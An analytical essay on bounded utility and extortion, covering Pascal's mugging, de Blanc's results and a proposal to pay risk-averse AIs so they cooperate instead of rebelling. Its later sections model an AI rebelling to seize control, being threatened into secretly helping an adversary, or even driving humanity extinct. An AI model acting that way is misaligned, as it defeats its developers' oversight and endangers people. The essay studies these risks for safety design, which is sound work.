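It is hard to define what the agent should dislike. According to the paper, such an agent might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, so its aversion has to distinguish blackmail from other payments. In the paper's example of the danger of having two such agents, they must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Each finds it terrible to receive less than 80%, so both get nothing. A floor's main advantage over this approach is that it requires no definition of blackmail.

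### Cutting the curve off or squeezing it

Two bounded utility functions can have opposite effects on a threat. If the trust's forest covers 1,000 hectares and the trust values each hectare at 1 unit, it loses h units when h hectares burn, up to 1,000.

One way to bound the loss is to truncate it at 100, so that the trust counts each hectare in full until it has lost 100 and ignores any further loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, describe capped damages in the same way, as equal to the harm if it is below the cap and to the cap otherwise.

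Another way is to squeeze the curve so that it levels off, while keeping the range from 0 to 1,000. For example, the trust's loss could be

1000(1 − e^(−h/100))

which rises quickly at first and then flattens as it approaches 1,000.

| Hectares threatened | Original loss | Truncated at 100 | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 393 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 632 |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 993 |
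| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | just under 1,000 |

Truncation weakens large threats and leaves small ones unchanged. Squeezing makes a threat to 10 hectares more than nine times as powerful and hardly weakens any threat. Even for a threat to the whole forest, the loss falls by only about 0.05.

The trust values its money as before, so these numbers determine how much the arsonist can extract. At a credibility of 50%, an arsonist who can burn 10 hectares could get 5 units from the original trust or the truncated one, but about 48 from the squeezed one. An arsonist who can burn all 1,000 hectares could get the whole 100 units from the original trust or the squeezed one, but only 50 from the truncated one.

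Squeezing fails because a curve that flattens early but still reaches 1,000 must start out steep. Here, losing the first hectare lowers the trust's utility by almost 10 units, where it used to lower it by 1. A designer who wants the agent to care less about each further loss, and then stretches the curve to fill the original range, makes the agent care far more about small losses.

A smooth curve can still protect the trust if it keeps the original slope at the start and gives up the original range. With a loss of

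100(1 − e^(−h/100))

a threat to 10 hectares costs 9.5 units, a threat to 100 hectares costs 63, and a threat to the whole forest costs almost exactly 100. This curve weakens every threat at least slightly, and it weakens the largest as much as truncation does. It also leaves the trust with some reason to save its last hectare, though a very small one: once 999 have burnt, the last is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

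## Why does a bound stop Pascal's mugger but not an armed robber?

Alice can certainly destroy Bob's money, and the arsonist can certainly burn the forest, so the only doubt is whether they will. A bound works far better against threateners who claim powers that hardly anyone would believe in and rely on the size of the threat to make up for its implausibility.

### A stranger with magic powers

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of that many threes. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is far larger.

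Yudkowsky imagined an agent using Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Magic powers take many bits to describe, so the stranger's story starts out extremely improbable. But a bigger number of victims needn't take many more bits, since going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds only an arrow. The threatened harm can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky's example is a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction hardly reduces it.

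An early commenter on the post objected that the stranger might just as well kill the people after getting his money, so the two possibilities cancel. This objection works only if they cancel exactly. If paying lowers the probability of the deaths even slightly, that reduction multiplied by 3^^^^3 still far outweighs five dollars. Yudkowsky expected a person to laugh off the threat but feared that an AI built to calculate expected utilities would not. He admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

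In Bostrom's (2009) short dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger starts out as an ordinary robber. He threatens to shoot Pascal, finds that he has forgotten his gun, and offers a reward instead. He promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal's utility function is unbounded, and he considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

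A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, notes that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail works against Yudkowsky's stranger but not Bostrom's, who makes no threat. A bounded utility function can handle both, because its floor limits what Yudkowsky's stranger can threaten and its ceiling limits what Bostrom's can promise.

### The least credibility that can work

Suppose the wallet is worth one millionth of the victim's range, the distance between the lowest and highest utility he can have. Punishment can't lower his utility by more than the whole range, so his critical risk, the probability of punishment above which he gives up the wallet, is at least one in a million. If the threat's credibility is lower than that, he keeps the wallet.

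The table compares this victim with one whose utility has no lower bound. Both value the wallet at 1 unit, and the bounded victim starts at his maximum utility and can lose at most a million units.

| Harm the mugger names | Credibility needed, no floor | Credibility needed, with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
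| 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million |

The victim without a floor is safe only if the mugger's credibility falls as fast as the number grows. At first, Bostrom's Pascal does become more sceptical as the number rises. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000, since he doubts that the man has that much. Without a bound, his scepticism would have to keep growing as fast as any number the mugger could name. The bounded victim can refuse even if he thinks the mugger is equally likely to carry out threats of any size.

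At one chance in 10 quadrillion, the bounded victim would give up at most a ten-billionth of his wallet. To get all of it, the mugger would need evidence that made his story ten billion times as probable. He could also ask for less, because the probability he needs is proportional to his demand. Under a rule of ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff, the size of his demand would make no difference.

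In the forum discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant objected that the mugging would still work if the bounds were wide enough. Bostrom's Pascal would still hand over his wallet if the ceiling on his utility were more than 10 quadrillion happy days (about 27 trillion years) above his current level, but not if it were lower.

### If the mugger had remembered his gun

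Now suppose the robber does have his gun. Death would lower the victim's utility by half its range, and the victim thinks the robber is 20% likely to shoot if he refuses. Refusing therefore lowers his expected utility by a tenth of the range, so he would give up anything worth less than that. A tenth of the range is worth 100,000 wallets. If the robber wants only one wallet, the threat works at any probability above 1 in 500,000, and 20% is 100,000 times that.

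Moving the bounds affects the mugger and the robber differently. If a designer widens the range to a billion wallets and leaves the value of death at 500,000, the mugger needs a credibility of only one in a billion instead of one in a million, while the robber's position stays the same. Narrowing the range affects the robber only once the floor rises above the value of death. For the victim to keep his wallet at 20% credibility, the floor would have to be less than five wallets below his current position. He would then also accept a 20% risk of death to fetch a dropped wallet from a busy road.

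A threat of credibility p can extract at most p times the victim's utility range. This limit is tiny for Pascal's mugger, whose leverage comes from the size of his threat, and large for an armed robber, whose leverage comes from his credibility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that anyone can take free money from an agent that gives in to Pascal's mugger, and that an agent with bounded utility can't be exploited this way. The argument holds for threats that nobody has much reason to believe, provided the bound is tight enough, but it doesn't hold for credible threats such as an armed robber's.

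### Why unbounded expectations break down

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that, for a broad class of agents with unbounded utility functions, a better theory of probability can't stop the mugger by making his credibility fall quickly enough.

De Blanc's agent faces an unknown environment, represented as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, whose output will determine its utility. It gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities needn't be computable, but a positive computable function must set a lower limit on them. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable, expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded. An expected utility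 converges when the sum that defines it settles on a finite total.

The proof makes the mugger's trick precise. De Blanc lists all computer programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the new input. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. He constructs hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has observed but give the new input an outcome whose utility is at least as large as B in absolute value. A computable function sets a lower bound on the probabilities of these hypotheses, so they can't shrink as fast as B grows. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each add or subtract at least 1 unit of expected utility, and the sum doesn't converge.

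This happens even if no mugger appears, because the agent already considers the extravagant hypotheses. Its expected utility is undefined whether it pays or refuses, so it can't choose between the two by comparing expected utilities.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility is unbounded above in a way a program can detect, the expected utility of every policy is undefined or plus infinity. If it is unbounded below in such a way, the expected utility is undefined or minus infinity, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. He calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends but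 not about the family and friends themselves.

He lists several possible remedies. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply, though expected utility might still diverge. The utility function could also be uncomputable, and he gives an example that is unbounded but has finite expectations. The agent could also rule out some computable environments. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy because it guarantees convergence.

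The main alternative to a bound is to rule out hypotheses or make them improbable enough. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an agent that values each planet at 1 unit and gives probability 1/2ⁿ to the universe having exactly n planets. Its utility is unbounded, yet the expected number of planets is 2. The post's author replied that this takes a very strange prior that penalises things for being big. The reply seems right for Solomonoff-style agents, which can't treat a universe of 3^^^^3 planets as that improbable because it is so easy to describe. Another proposed counterexample, in the thread *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, fails because its author chose which worlds fit the agent's observations, whereas de Blanc requires the agent to take every computable one seriously.

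As with McGee's argument, any bound is enough, even one so high that Bostrom's mugger would still get the wallet.

### Not knowing how close the bound is

The figure of one in a million rests on the assumption that the victim knows where he stands within his utility range. His position affects both what the wallet is worth to him and how much he can lose. Suppose his utility again follows the curve w/(w + 1,000,000), with a floor of 0 at zero wealth, and a mugger demands $100 and threatens to bring him down to the floor. A victim with $1 million gives in once the threat's credibility reaches 1 in 20,000. A victim with $10 million cares less about the $100 and has more utility to lose, so he gives in at about 1 in 1.1 million.

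If he doesn't know which fortune he has and thinks them equally likely, he should average both losses before dividing, which gives a critical risk of about 1 in 55,000. An average of this kind always lies between the lowest and highest figures included in it. Uncertainty about the bound is therefore not by itself a reason to pay the mugger, as long as the mugger is equally credible in every case.

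The case is harder when the mugger's story is about how close the victim already is to the bound. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a utopia whose historians report a similarly happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation faked the records. If the records are true, the world is already near the bound, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A bounded utility function can then rank that benefit below one that goes to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

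A mugger could exploit this. Suppose an agent remembers such a long and happy life that a wallet is worth only a trillionth of a unit to it. It thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that these memories are false, in which case the wallet is worth a full unit and the agent is a million units below its ceiling. A stranger tells it that the memories are false and offers a truly happy life in exchange for the wallet. The agent thinks that if the memories are false, there is a one-in-1,000 chance he will deliver. The expected gain from accepting is a millionth of a unit and the expected loss is about a billionth, so the agent accepts, although the probability that the stranger delivers is only one in a trillion.

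This gap in the protection is real but limited. Hardly anything is at stake if the agent's memories are true, so it can nearly ignore that case. If they are false, the stranger still needs a credibility of one in a million, and he has one in 1,000, so the agent hands over the wallet. If the agent put his credibility at one in 10 quadrillion even supposing its memories were false, it would keep the wallet, however much he promised.

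Beckstead and Thomas object more broadly that if the total amount of good in the universe determines how close we are to the bound, the value of helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could depend on what happened long ago in remote galaxies. One way to avoid this is to apply the bound only to the difference the agent makes, so that the agent always knows how close it is to the bound. They mention this idea but cite work that raises objections to it.

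### When more victims stop counting

Yudkowsky's stranger threatens people, and a floor on utility means that beyond some point it hardly matters how many. Suppose an agent's loss from n deaths follows the same kind of curve as the trust's smooth cap on its forest:

1,000,000,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000,000,000))

The first death lowers the agent's utility by about 1 unit, and no number of deaths can lower it by more than a billion units. Eight billion deaths lower it by 99.97% of that maximum. The agent would therefore prefer a 99.9% chance of 80 billion deaths, with a 0.1% chance of none, to the certainty of 8 billion.

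Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it implies that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. In their opening example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if the person accepts a 0.1% cut in the probability of getting them, and then repeats the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving the night is below one in 10²¹. A timid theory implies that the person should refuse one of the trades. The alternatives are to deny that "better than" is transitive or to adopt a reckless theory, which implies that any tiny chance of a good thing is worth accepting if the good thing is large enough. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function has an upper bound, and reckless otherwise.

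They argue that timidity is a problem even when nobody is being offered certain death. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, but only 999 in the one win in a hundred where the rescue equipment fails. This seems a clear improvement, and so does the next change, to 100,000 lives and 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and saves nobody if the equipment fails. A timid theory can rank this below the original raffle, and must then hold that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

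The corresponding view about harms, "negative timidity", requires a lower bound on utility. Beckstead and Thomas find the view even less plausible, because further years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up, and because it makes an agent seek extreme risks when outcomes are terrible, as in the gamble with 80 billion lives.

Having no bound causes problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent must violate at least one very plausible principle for ranking gambles. Given weak further assumptions, it will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite good. They find all the options unpalatable and do not resolve the paradox.

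The floor can also be much lower. Suppose deaths can lower utility by at most a trillion units, so that both billions in the formula become trillions. The eight-billionth death then counts 99% as much as the first, so the agent treats catastrophes on the scale of the present world almost as an unbounded agent would. If a wallet is worth a thousandth of a life, a mugger who threatens only deaths still needs a credibility of one in a quadrillion to get it, ten times what Bostrom's Pascal gives his mugger. With a floor a thousand times lower, a threat of deaths with the credibility Bostrom's Pascal assigns would succeed, so a designer has to choose between caring about still larger catastrophes and refusing still less credible threats.

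A weaker form of the objection still applies. Under the trillion-unit cap, once ten trillion people have died, all further deaths together count for no more than the first 45 million did. How much this matters depends on whether the agent will ever face a choice on that scale.

A designer who accepts these costs can still lose the protection through moral uncertainty. Suppose an agent gives some credence to several theories of value, each with its own utility function, and follows them whenever none of them disagrees. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that, if the agent also maximises expected utility, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If even one of these is unbounded, so is the sum, however little credence the agent gives that theory. A smaller weight only means the mugger has to name a bigger number. The agent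 could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most probable, an approach some philosophers defend. Its designer could instead bound the sum directly, but then the agent will sometimes have to depart from its theories even where none of them disagrees.

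## Does it matter whether utility is bounded above or below?

A lower bound on utility limits the force of Pascal's mugger's threats, and an upper bound limits the force of his promises. Against an ordinary threat, a lower bound usually protects the victim, because it tends to make the utility function convex, while an upper bound usually makes him more vulnerable, because it tends to make the function concave.

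Suppose a threatener demands $100 and threatens to destroy $1,000 if the victim refuses. The critical risk is 10% for a victim who values money linearly. Now give him the CARA function, 1 − e^(−αw), with α at 0.01. This function has a ceiling but no floor, and the formula derived earlier gives

p* = (e^1 − 1) / (e^10 − 1) = 1.718 / 22,025

which is about 0.008%. The victim pays if he sees even one chance in 12,000 that the threatener will act.

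The mirror image of this function is e^(αw), which has a floor at 0 and no ceiling, and which flattens out as losses grow. Wealth cancels here too, leaving

p* = (1 − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−10)) = 0.6321 / 0.99995

or about 63%. This victim keeps his money even if he thinks the threatener is more likely than not to punish him.

We can see where the difference comes from by splitting the $1,000 into ten successive losses of $100 and counting the first as 1 unit of utility in each case.

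| | Linear | CARA (ceiling only) | Mirror image (floor only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Fifth | 1 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Tenth | 1 | 8,103 | 0.00012 |
| All ten together | 10 | 12,818 | 1.58 |
| Critical risk | 10% | 0.008% | 63% |

The victim suffers only the first $100 loss if he pays, but all ten losses if he is punished. If his utility curve levels off towards a ceiling, it gets steeper as he loses money, so the later losses do far more harm than the first. If it levels off towards a floor, it gets shallower as he loses money, and the first loss does most of the harm.

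### Why a ceiling must help threateners somewhere

A function is convex if its slope never falls as value rises, and concave if its slope never rises. A straight line is both. A designer who wanted to weaken threats everywhere, or at least strengthen none, would choose a convex function, because each further dollar the victim lost would then matter no more than the one before. But an increasing function that is bounded above and below can't be convex throughout if value has no upper limit.

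To prove it, take any two amounts a and b, with a below b. The average slope between them is

m = (u(b) − u(a)) / (b − a)

which is positive because the function is increasing. If the function is convex, its slope beyond b is at least m, so for any further amount n

u(b + n) ≥ u(b) + m · n

However small m is, the right-hand side exceeds any ceiling once n is large enough, so an increasing function with a ceiling cannot be convex everywhere.

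If u is not convex, there are three amounts t < c < s for which u(c) lies above the straight line from u(t) to u(s). When a threat has these amounts as its outcomes, the bounded agent's critical risk is lower than a linear agent's. So at least one threat works better on the bounded agent than on the linear one.

The proof uses only the ceiling. The same argument upside down shows that an increasing function with a floor can't be concave throughout if value has no lower limit, so at least one threat works less well on it. A function with both bounds must do some of each. A simple example is the S-shaped curve

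u(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/100))

where x is the victim's distance in dollars from the curve's midpoint. Here is his critical risk for the same demand of $100 and the same threatened loss of $1,000.

| Victim's starting position | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| $500 below the midpoint | 63% |
| At the midpoint | 46% |
| $500 above | 1.1% |
| $1,000 above | 0.016% |

A linear agent would be at 10% in every row. The S-shaped agent is hard to extort when things are going badly for it and very easy to extort when they are going well.

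### When value itself has limits

The proof needs room for n to grow. If the amount of the good can't go beyond some maximum, a function can be increasing, convex and bounded at both ends. An example is u(x) = x², where x runs from 0 to 1 and might be the share of a forest still standing. Suppose a trust has the whole forest and an arsonist will burn it all unless the trust lets him fell a tenth. The critical risk is (1 − 0.81)/1, or 19%, compared with 10% on a straight line. For any starting share s, demand d and larger threatened loss L,

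p* = (d/L) × (2s − d)/(2s − L)

and the second fraction is always above 1, so the curve weakens every threat of this kind.

Its drawback is that it leads to risk-seeking. The trust would give up a certain 70% of the forest, which it values at 0.49, for an even chance of keeping all or none of it, which it values at 0.5. The mirror-image victim is even more reckless. He would risk losing $1,000, or any larger sum, on a coin toss to win $70, whereas the CARA victim would refuse to risk $70 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

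For some purposes that extreme caution is exactly what a designer wants.

### A proposal to give AI systems a ceiling

Forethought's report on risk-averse AIs, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, is a serious attempt to use such caution. They imagine an AI that training has left with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips. The AI has little reason not to rebel, because its developers will modify it or shut it down if it pursues its goal openly. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money largely as it likes, so that it has something to lose.

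If the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. A ceiling makes it much cheaper. The authors' main example is an AI with a CARA function and α at 0.01. It thinks that rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and will otherwise leave it with nothing, and that the humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. Since no prize can have a utility above 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating is worth

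0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

which passes 0.5 once x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. The authors give the figure as about $394. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future pay at 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

The ceiling is one of their main reasons for choosing CARA. Without it, a large enough prize would always make the AI rebel, however unlikely it was to succeed and however reliable its pay. Another reason is that a CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth, so developers can work out the right answer to a training question without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns. CARA also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a reflective AI would find no obvious inconsistency in its preferences that gave it a reason to change them.

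An AI can be too risk-averse. Once α passes about 0.07, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

### Large promises and large threats

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's cooperation, outsiders might buy it too. Forethought answers that the AI will probably trust its developers more, because the developers can build a record of paying, whereas a stranger's offer might be a test or might go unpaid. Because the AI is risk-averse, the stranger can't make up for this lack of trust with a bigger offer. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay it $394 and a 50% chance that the stranger will pay, it stays with the developers even if the stranger offers the universe.

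This is an advantage of the ceiling, and it is the same protection a ceiling gives against Bostrom's mugger, but it doesn't protect against threats. Suppose the example AI has $2,000 in savings and cares only about its own resources. The table shows the most it would pay for a promise of the universe and the most it would pay to remove a threat to take all its savings.

| Credibility | For the promise | Against the threat |
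|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $1,931 |
| 1% | $1.01 | $1,539 |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.0001 | $619 |

At low credibility, the value of the promise falls in proportion to the credibility, but the amount the AI would pay to avoid the threat falls far more slowly. If its savings are large enough, the AI would give up all but 100 × ln(1/p) dollars, where p is the threat's credibility. At a credibility of 1%, it would keep about $460. If it had $1 million and the threat's credibility were one in a million, it would still hand over all but about $1,400, while an agent with linear utility would pay $1.

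The developers couldn't solve this by offering the AI a larger reward for resisting the threat. In an online discussion of Forethought's proposal, Thornley pointed out that a salary worth $800 already gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if it were more than 99.97% sure of success. A reward for resisting can therefore add no more than about 0.0003 to its utility. A threat to leave the AI with nothing puts the other 0.9997 at risk, which outweighs any such reward once the AI thinks there is more than about a 0.03% chance that the threat will be carried out.

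Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error. Higher pay makes rebellion less attractive, but it also gives a threatener more to threaten. Milder risk aversion doesn't avoid the problem either. With α at 0.000001, the AI responds to a $1,000 threat almost as a linear agent would, but the developers have to offer it about $3.94 million. If someone threatens that whole salary and demands a tenth of it, the critical risk is just under 1%, the same as for the AI with the $394 salary, because the required pay rises in step as α falls.

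### Red paperclips

An AI that cares only about its own resources can lose no more than it has. Forethought also considers an AI that cares about the state of the world, whose value to it can fall far below zero. This AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is now the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and each dollar can create a blue paperclip or prevent a red one.

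In the paper's example, this AI refuses a gamble with a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, no matter how many blue ones it would get otherwise. Two thousand red paperclips have a utility of 1 − e^20, or about −485 million. Even at those odds, they lower the gamble's expected utility by 4.85, while blue paperclips can raise it by at most 1.

This raises the worry that such an AI would seize control to rule out catastrophes. The paper's reply is that the AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. In the paper's example, there is a 20% background risk of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would remove. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so it lowers the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but there is a 51% chance that it will have been paid and can make 394 blue paperclips. Because the utility curve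 is so steep at that depth, those 394 paperclips cancel about 98% of the catastrophe's disutility. Counting an unsoftened catastrophe as 1, the expected disutility is 0.1 if the AI rebels and 0.09998 if it cooperates, so it cooperates by a narrow margin.

They are less confident about instructions that make a catastrophe more likely. An AI that is more than 50% sure it could spend its pay if catastrophe strikes will follow an instruction that doubles the risk. At 90%, it will tolerate a tenfold increase. But an instruction might multiply a tiny initial risk by 1,000, and the AI would then need to be more than 99.9% sure. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a small risk of something worse. They therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints. They think it fits better with following instructions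 within fixed limits, where the worst outcome might be an egregious breach of those limits by the AI itself.

These replies address a catastrophe that the AI faces whatever it does, whereas a threatener makes the catastrophe depend on the AI's answer. Suppose he threatens the AI with 2,000 red paperclips unless it does something as bad for it as losing 100 blue ones. Its critical risk is then 1.718 divided by 485 million, or about one in 280 million. The report's discussion of outsiders covers their offers but not their threats.

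### The argument over extortion

Wei Dai, commenting online on Forethought's proposal, considered the missing case. He imagined a foreign adversary threatening the AI with the loss of its data centres and everything it owns unless the AI secretly helps. For the AI that hates red paperclips, the adversary would threaten to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, so that nobody could ever make blue ones. He thought the AI would give in to either threat because that seemed the best way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

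Thornley acknowledged that "there's more analysis to do here" but expected risk-averse AIs to handle threats well. His main argument was that developers can threaten to take away the AI's salary if it helps the adversary, and can make this threat more believable than the adversary's. Developers can watch the AI closely and have a record of doing what they say. The adversary's message might be a test, and even a real adversary may not be able to tell whether the AI has obeyed. Cutting off a salary is also much less drastic than attacking a data centre.

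He compared two ratios. The first is how much refusing multiplies the probability that the adversary carries out the threat. The second is how much giving in multiplies the probability that the AI fails to soften the catastrophe, since it may lose the developers' support by giving in. The AI gives in if the first ratio is larger. For example, if refusing makes the attack ten times as likely, but giving in makes the AI twenty times as likely to fail to soften it, the AI does better to refuse.

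Wei Dai replied that nothing could soften his second catastrophe, because it ends with the destruction of the Earth. The developers' ratio would be about 1, and the adversary would need hardly any credibility, as long as giving in made the attack less likely. Thornley answered that developers could promise extra pay to any AI that brought them evidence of a threat. If that weren't enough, they could threaten to make a few red paperclips themselves, or frequently set traps that carried a tiny chance of real red paperclips if an AI fell for one. He wasn't sure developers would find this ethically acceptable.

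Thornley is probably right about an AI that cares only about its own pay, because the developers control that pay and can see more of what the AI does. Wei Dai has the stronger case when the AI cares about the world and its utility is unbounded below. All of Thornley's remedies change the probabilities attached to the AI's choices but not the shape of its utility function. The critical risk therefore stays tiny, and the developers have to outdo the threats of anyone who can do something terrible.

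Wei Dai also objected that the developers themselves would become a constant danger to the AI, since they might ruin it by mistake or after a change of policy. He compared the arrangement to making a scientist work for nominal pay by holding something of great sentimental value to the scientist. Thornley answered that the AI would always care mostly about its next $400, which it would very probably receive before any such disaster. This answer is more convincing for an AI that spends its pay as it arrives than for one with savings, which could lose far more utility than its next $400 could add.

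Alex Mallen, another critic, thought that adversaries would find risk-averse AIs easy to manipulate. Thornley replied that once offers reach about $500, such an AI cares almost entirely about their credibility and hardly at all about their size. This is right about offers, but under CARA the size of a threat keeps mattering as long as the AI has more to lose.

### Does the training work?

All this assumes that developers can produce an AI with roughly the intended attitude to risk. They can train it on small gambles, but they need it to remain cautious when it has a chance of taking over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far such caution extends by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low and then offering it gambles with astronomically high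 stakes.

| Training method | Rate of choosing the safe option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on worked answers), with or without questions whose best options tie | about 70% |

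The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models. But this caution offers limited protection against takeover if an AI takes the risky option 30% of the time, and the team concludes that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later tried describing a character to the model instead of training it on gambles. They wrote short first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula. They gave the statements to a copy of each model and trained the original to answer as the copy did, using open-ended situations that were never in the test's format.

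They then changed the form of the questions, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words. On both Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose correctly at least 90% of the time, against 46–57% for models trained on the earlier question format. On two models from Google's Gemma family, the older methods did as well or better. The training also had side effects. The largest of the four models was too cautious on every question in a set of gambles close to the point of indifference, and all four came to favour immediate rewards more strongly. That stronger preference might make them more likely to give in to a threat, since the further threats that giving in invites come later.

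Thornley co-authored both studies, and the models have at most 31 billion parameters, so independent tests on larger models would add a lot of evidence.

None of the tests that Dhoot and colleagues describe includes a threatener, but one of their sample questions is structured like a threat. The model has $70,000 in the bank and can choose between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing all of it and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing all of it and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With α at 0.01, the correct answer is the first gamble, because the prizes hardly matter and it is less likely to end in ruin. An AI that applied the same rule to an extortionist would accept almost any loss short of ruin if giving in made ruin less likely.

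## What would cutting off utility at a floor achieve?

The AI that hates red paperclips is easy to threaten because its utility has no floor. A designer could add a floor so low that it would hardly ever affect the AI's other decisions. Stuart Armstrong's *Change utility, reduce extortion*, a short post published online on 28 April 2017, proposes this.

Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines a friendly AI, one that wants what is good for people. Its designers have concluded that it should maximise a utility function U. Because U is unbounded, another AI can threaten it with unlimited disutility. Armstrong had no full solution to extortion and offered the floor as a crude way to limit the damage.

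### How the cut-off works

The designers first choose a level of utility, z, below which U would never fall "naturally and realistically". Armstrong uses "naturally" to mean that incompetence or indifference couldn't push U below z, so an AI would have to cause the fall deliberately. He uses "realistically" to mean that the designers are confident that U is exceedingly unlikely to fall that far by chance, and that an AI whose goal is to minimise U is exceedingly unlikely to exist.

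They then replace U with

U′ = max(U, U(z))

which is U or its value at z, whichever is larger. Above z, nothing changes. Below z, the function is flat, so the AI is indifferent between an outcome slightly worse than z and one that is vastly worse. It still has a reason to climb out of the flat region, because anything above z is better.

Armstrong expected some readers to dislike the flatness, so he added another version, U″, with a turning point one unit lower, at z − 1. An extortionist will aim for exactly z − 1 and does not want to push U any lower. The AI still ranks outcomes below z − 1 in the correct order. Armstrong concedes that the function is "weird around z".

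Some weirdness is unavoidable. If the AI ranked every outcome correctly, it would mind something else more than z − 1, and an extortionist with enough power would threaten that instead. So the AI has to mind z − 1 more than outcomes that are really worse. Here is one function that behaves this way, made up for illustration:

U″ = U when U is at least z − 1

U″ = z − 1 + 1/(z − U) when U is lower

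An outcome 2 units below z gets a value of z − 0.5, one 10 units below gets z − 0.9, and one 1,000 units below gets z − 0.999. These are in the right order, but all are higher than z − 1. An AI at exactly z − 1 would therefore prefer things to get worse. Armstrong accepts such oddities because the AI would not want to be anywhere near z and would almost certainly not get there by accident.

### Ordinary loss, extinction and torment

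Suppose an AI looks after humanity, and a threatener demands something the AI values at 1 unit. He might threaten an ordinary loss of 10 units, human extinction (a loss of 1,000), or the deliberate torment of everyone alive (a loss of 1 million). The designers set a floor on the AI's utility just below extinction, so that any loss greater than 1,001 counts as 1,001.

| Threat | Critical risk, no floor | Critical risk, with floor |
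|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Torment | 0.0001% | 0.0999% |

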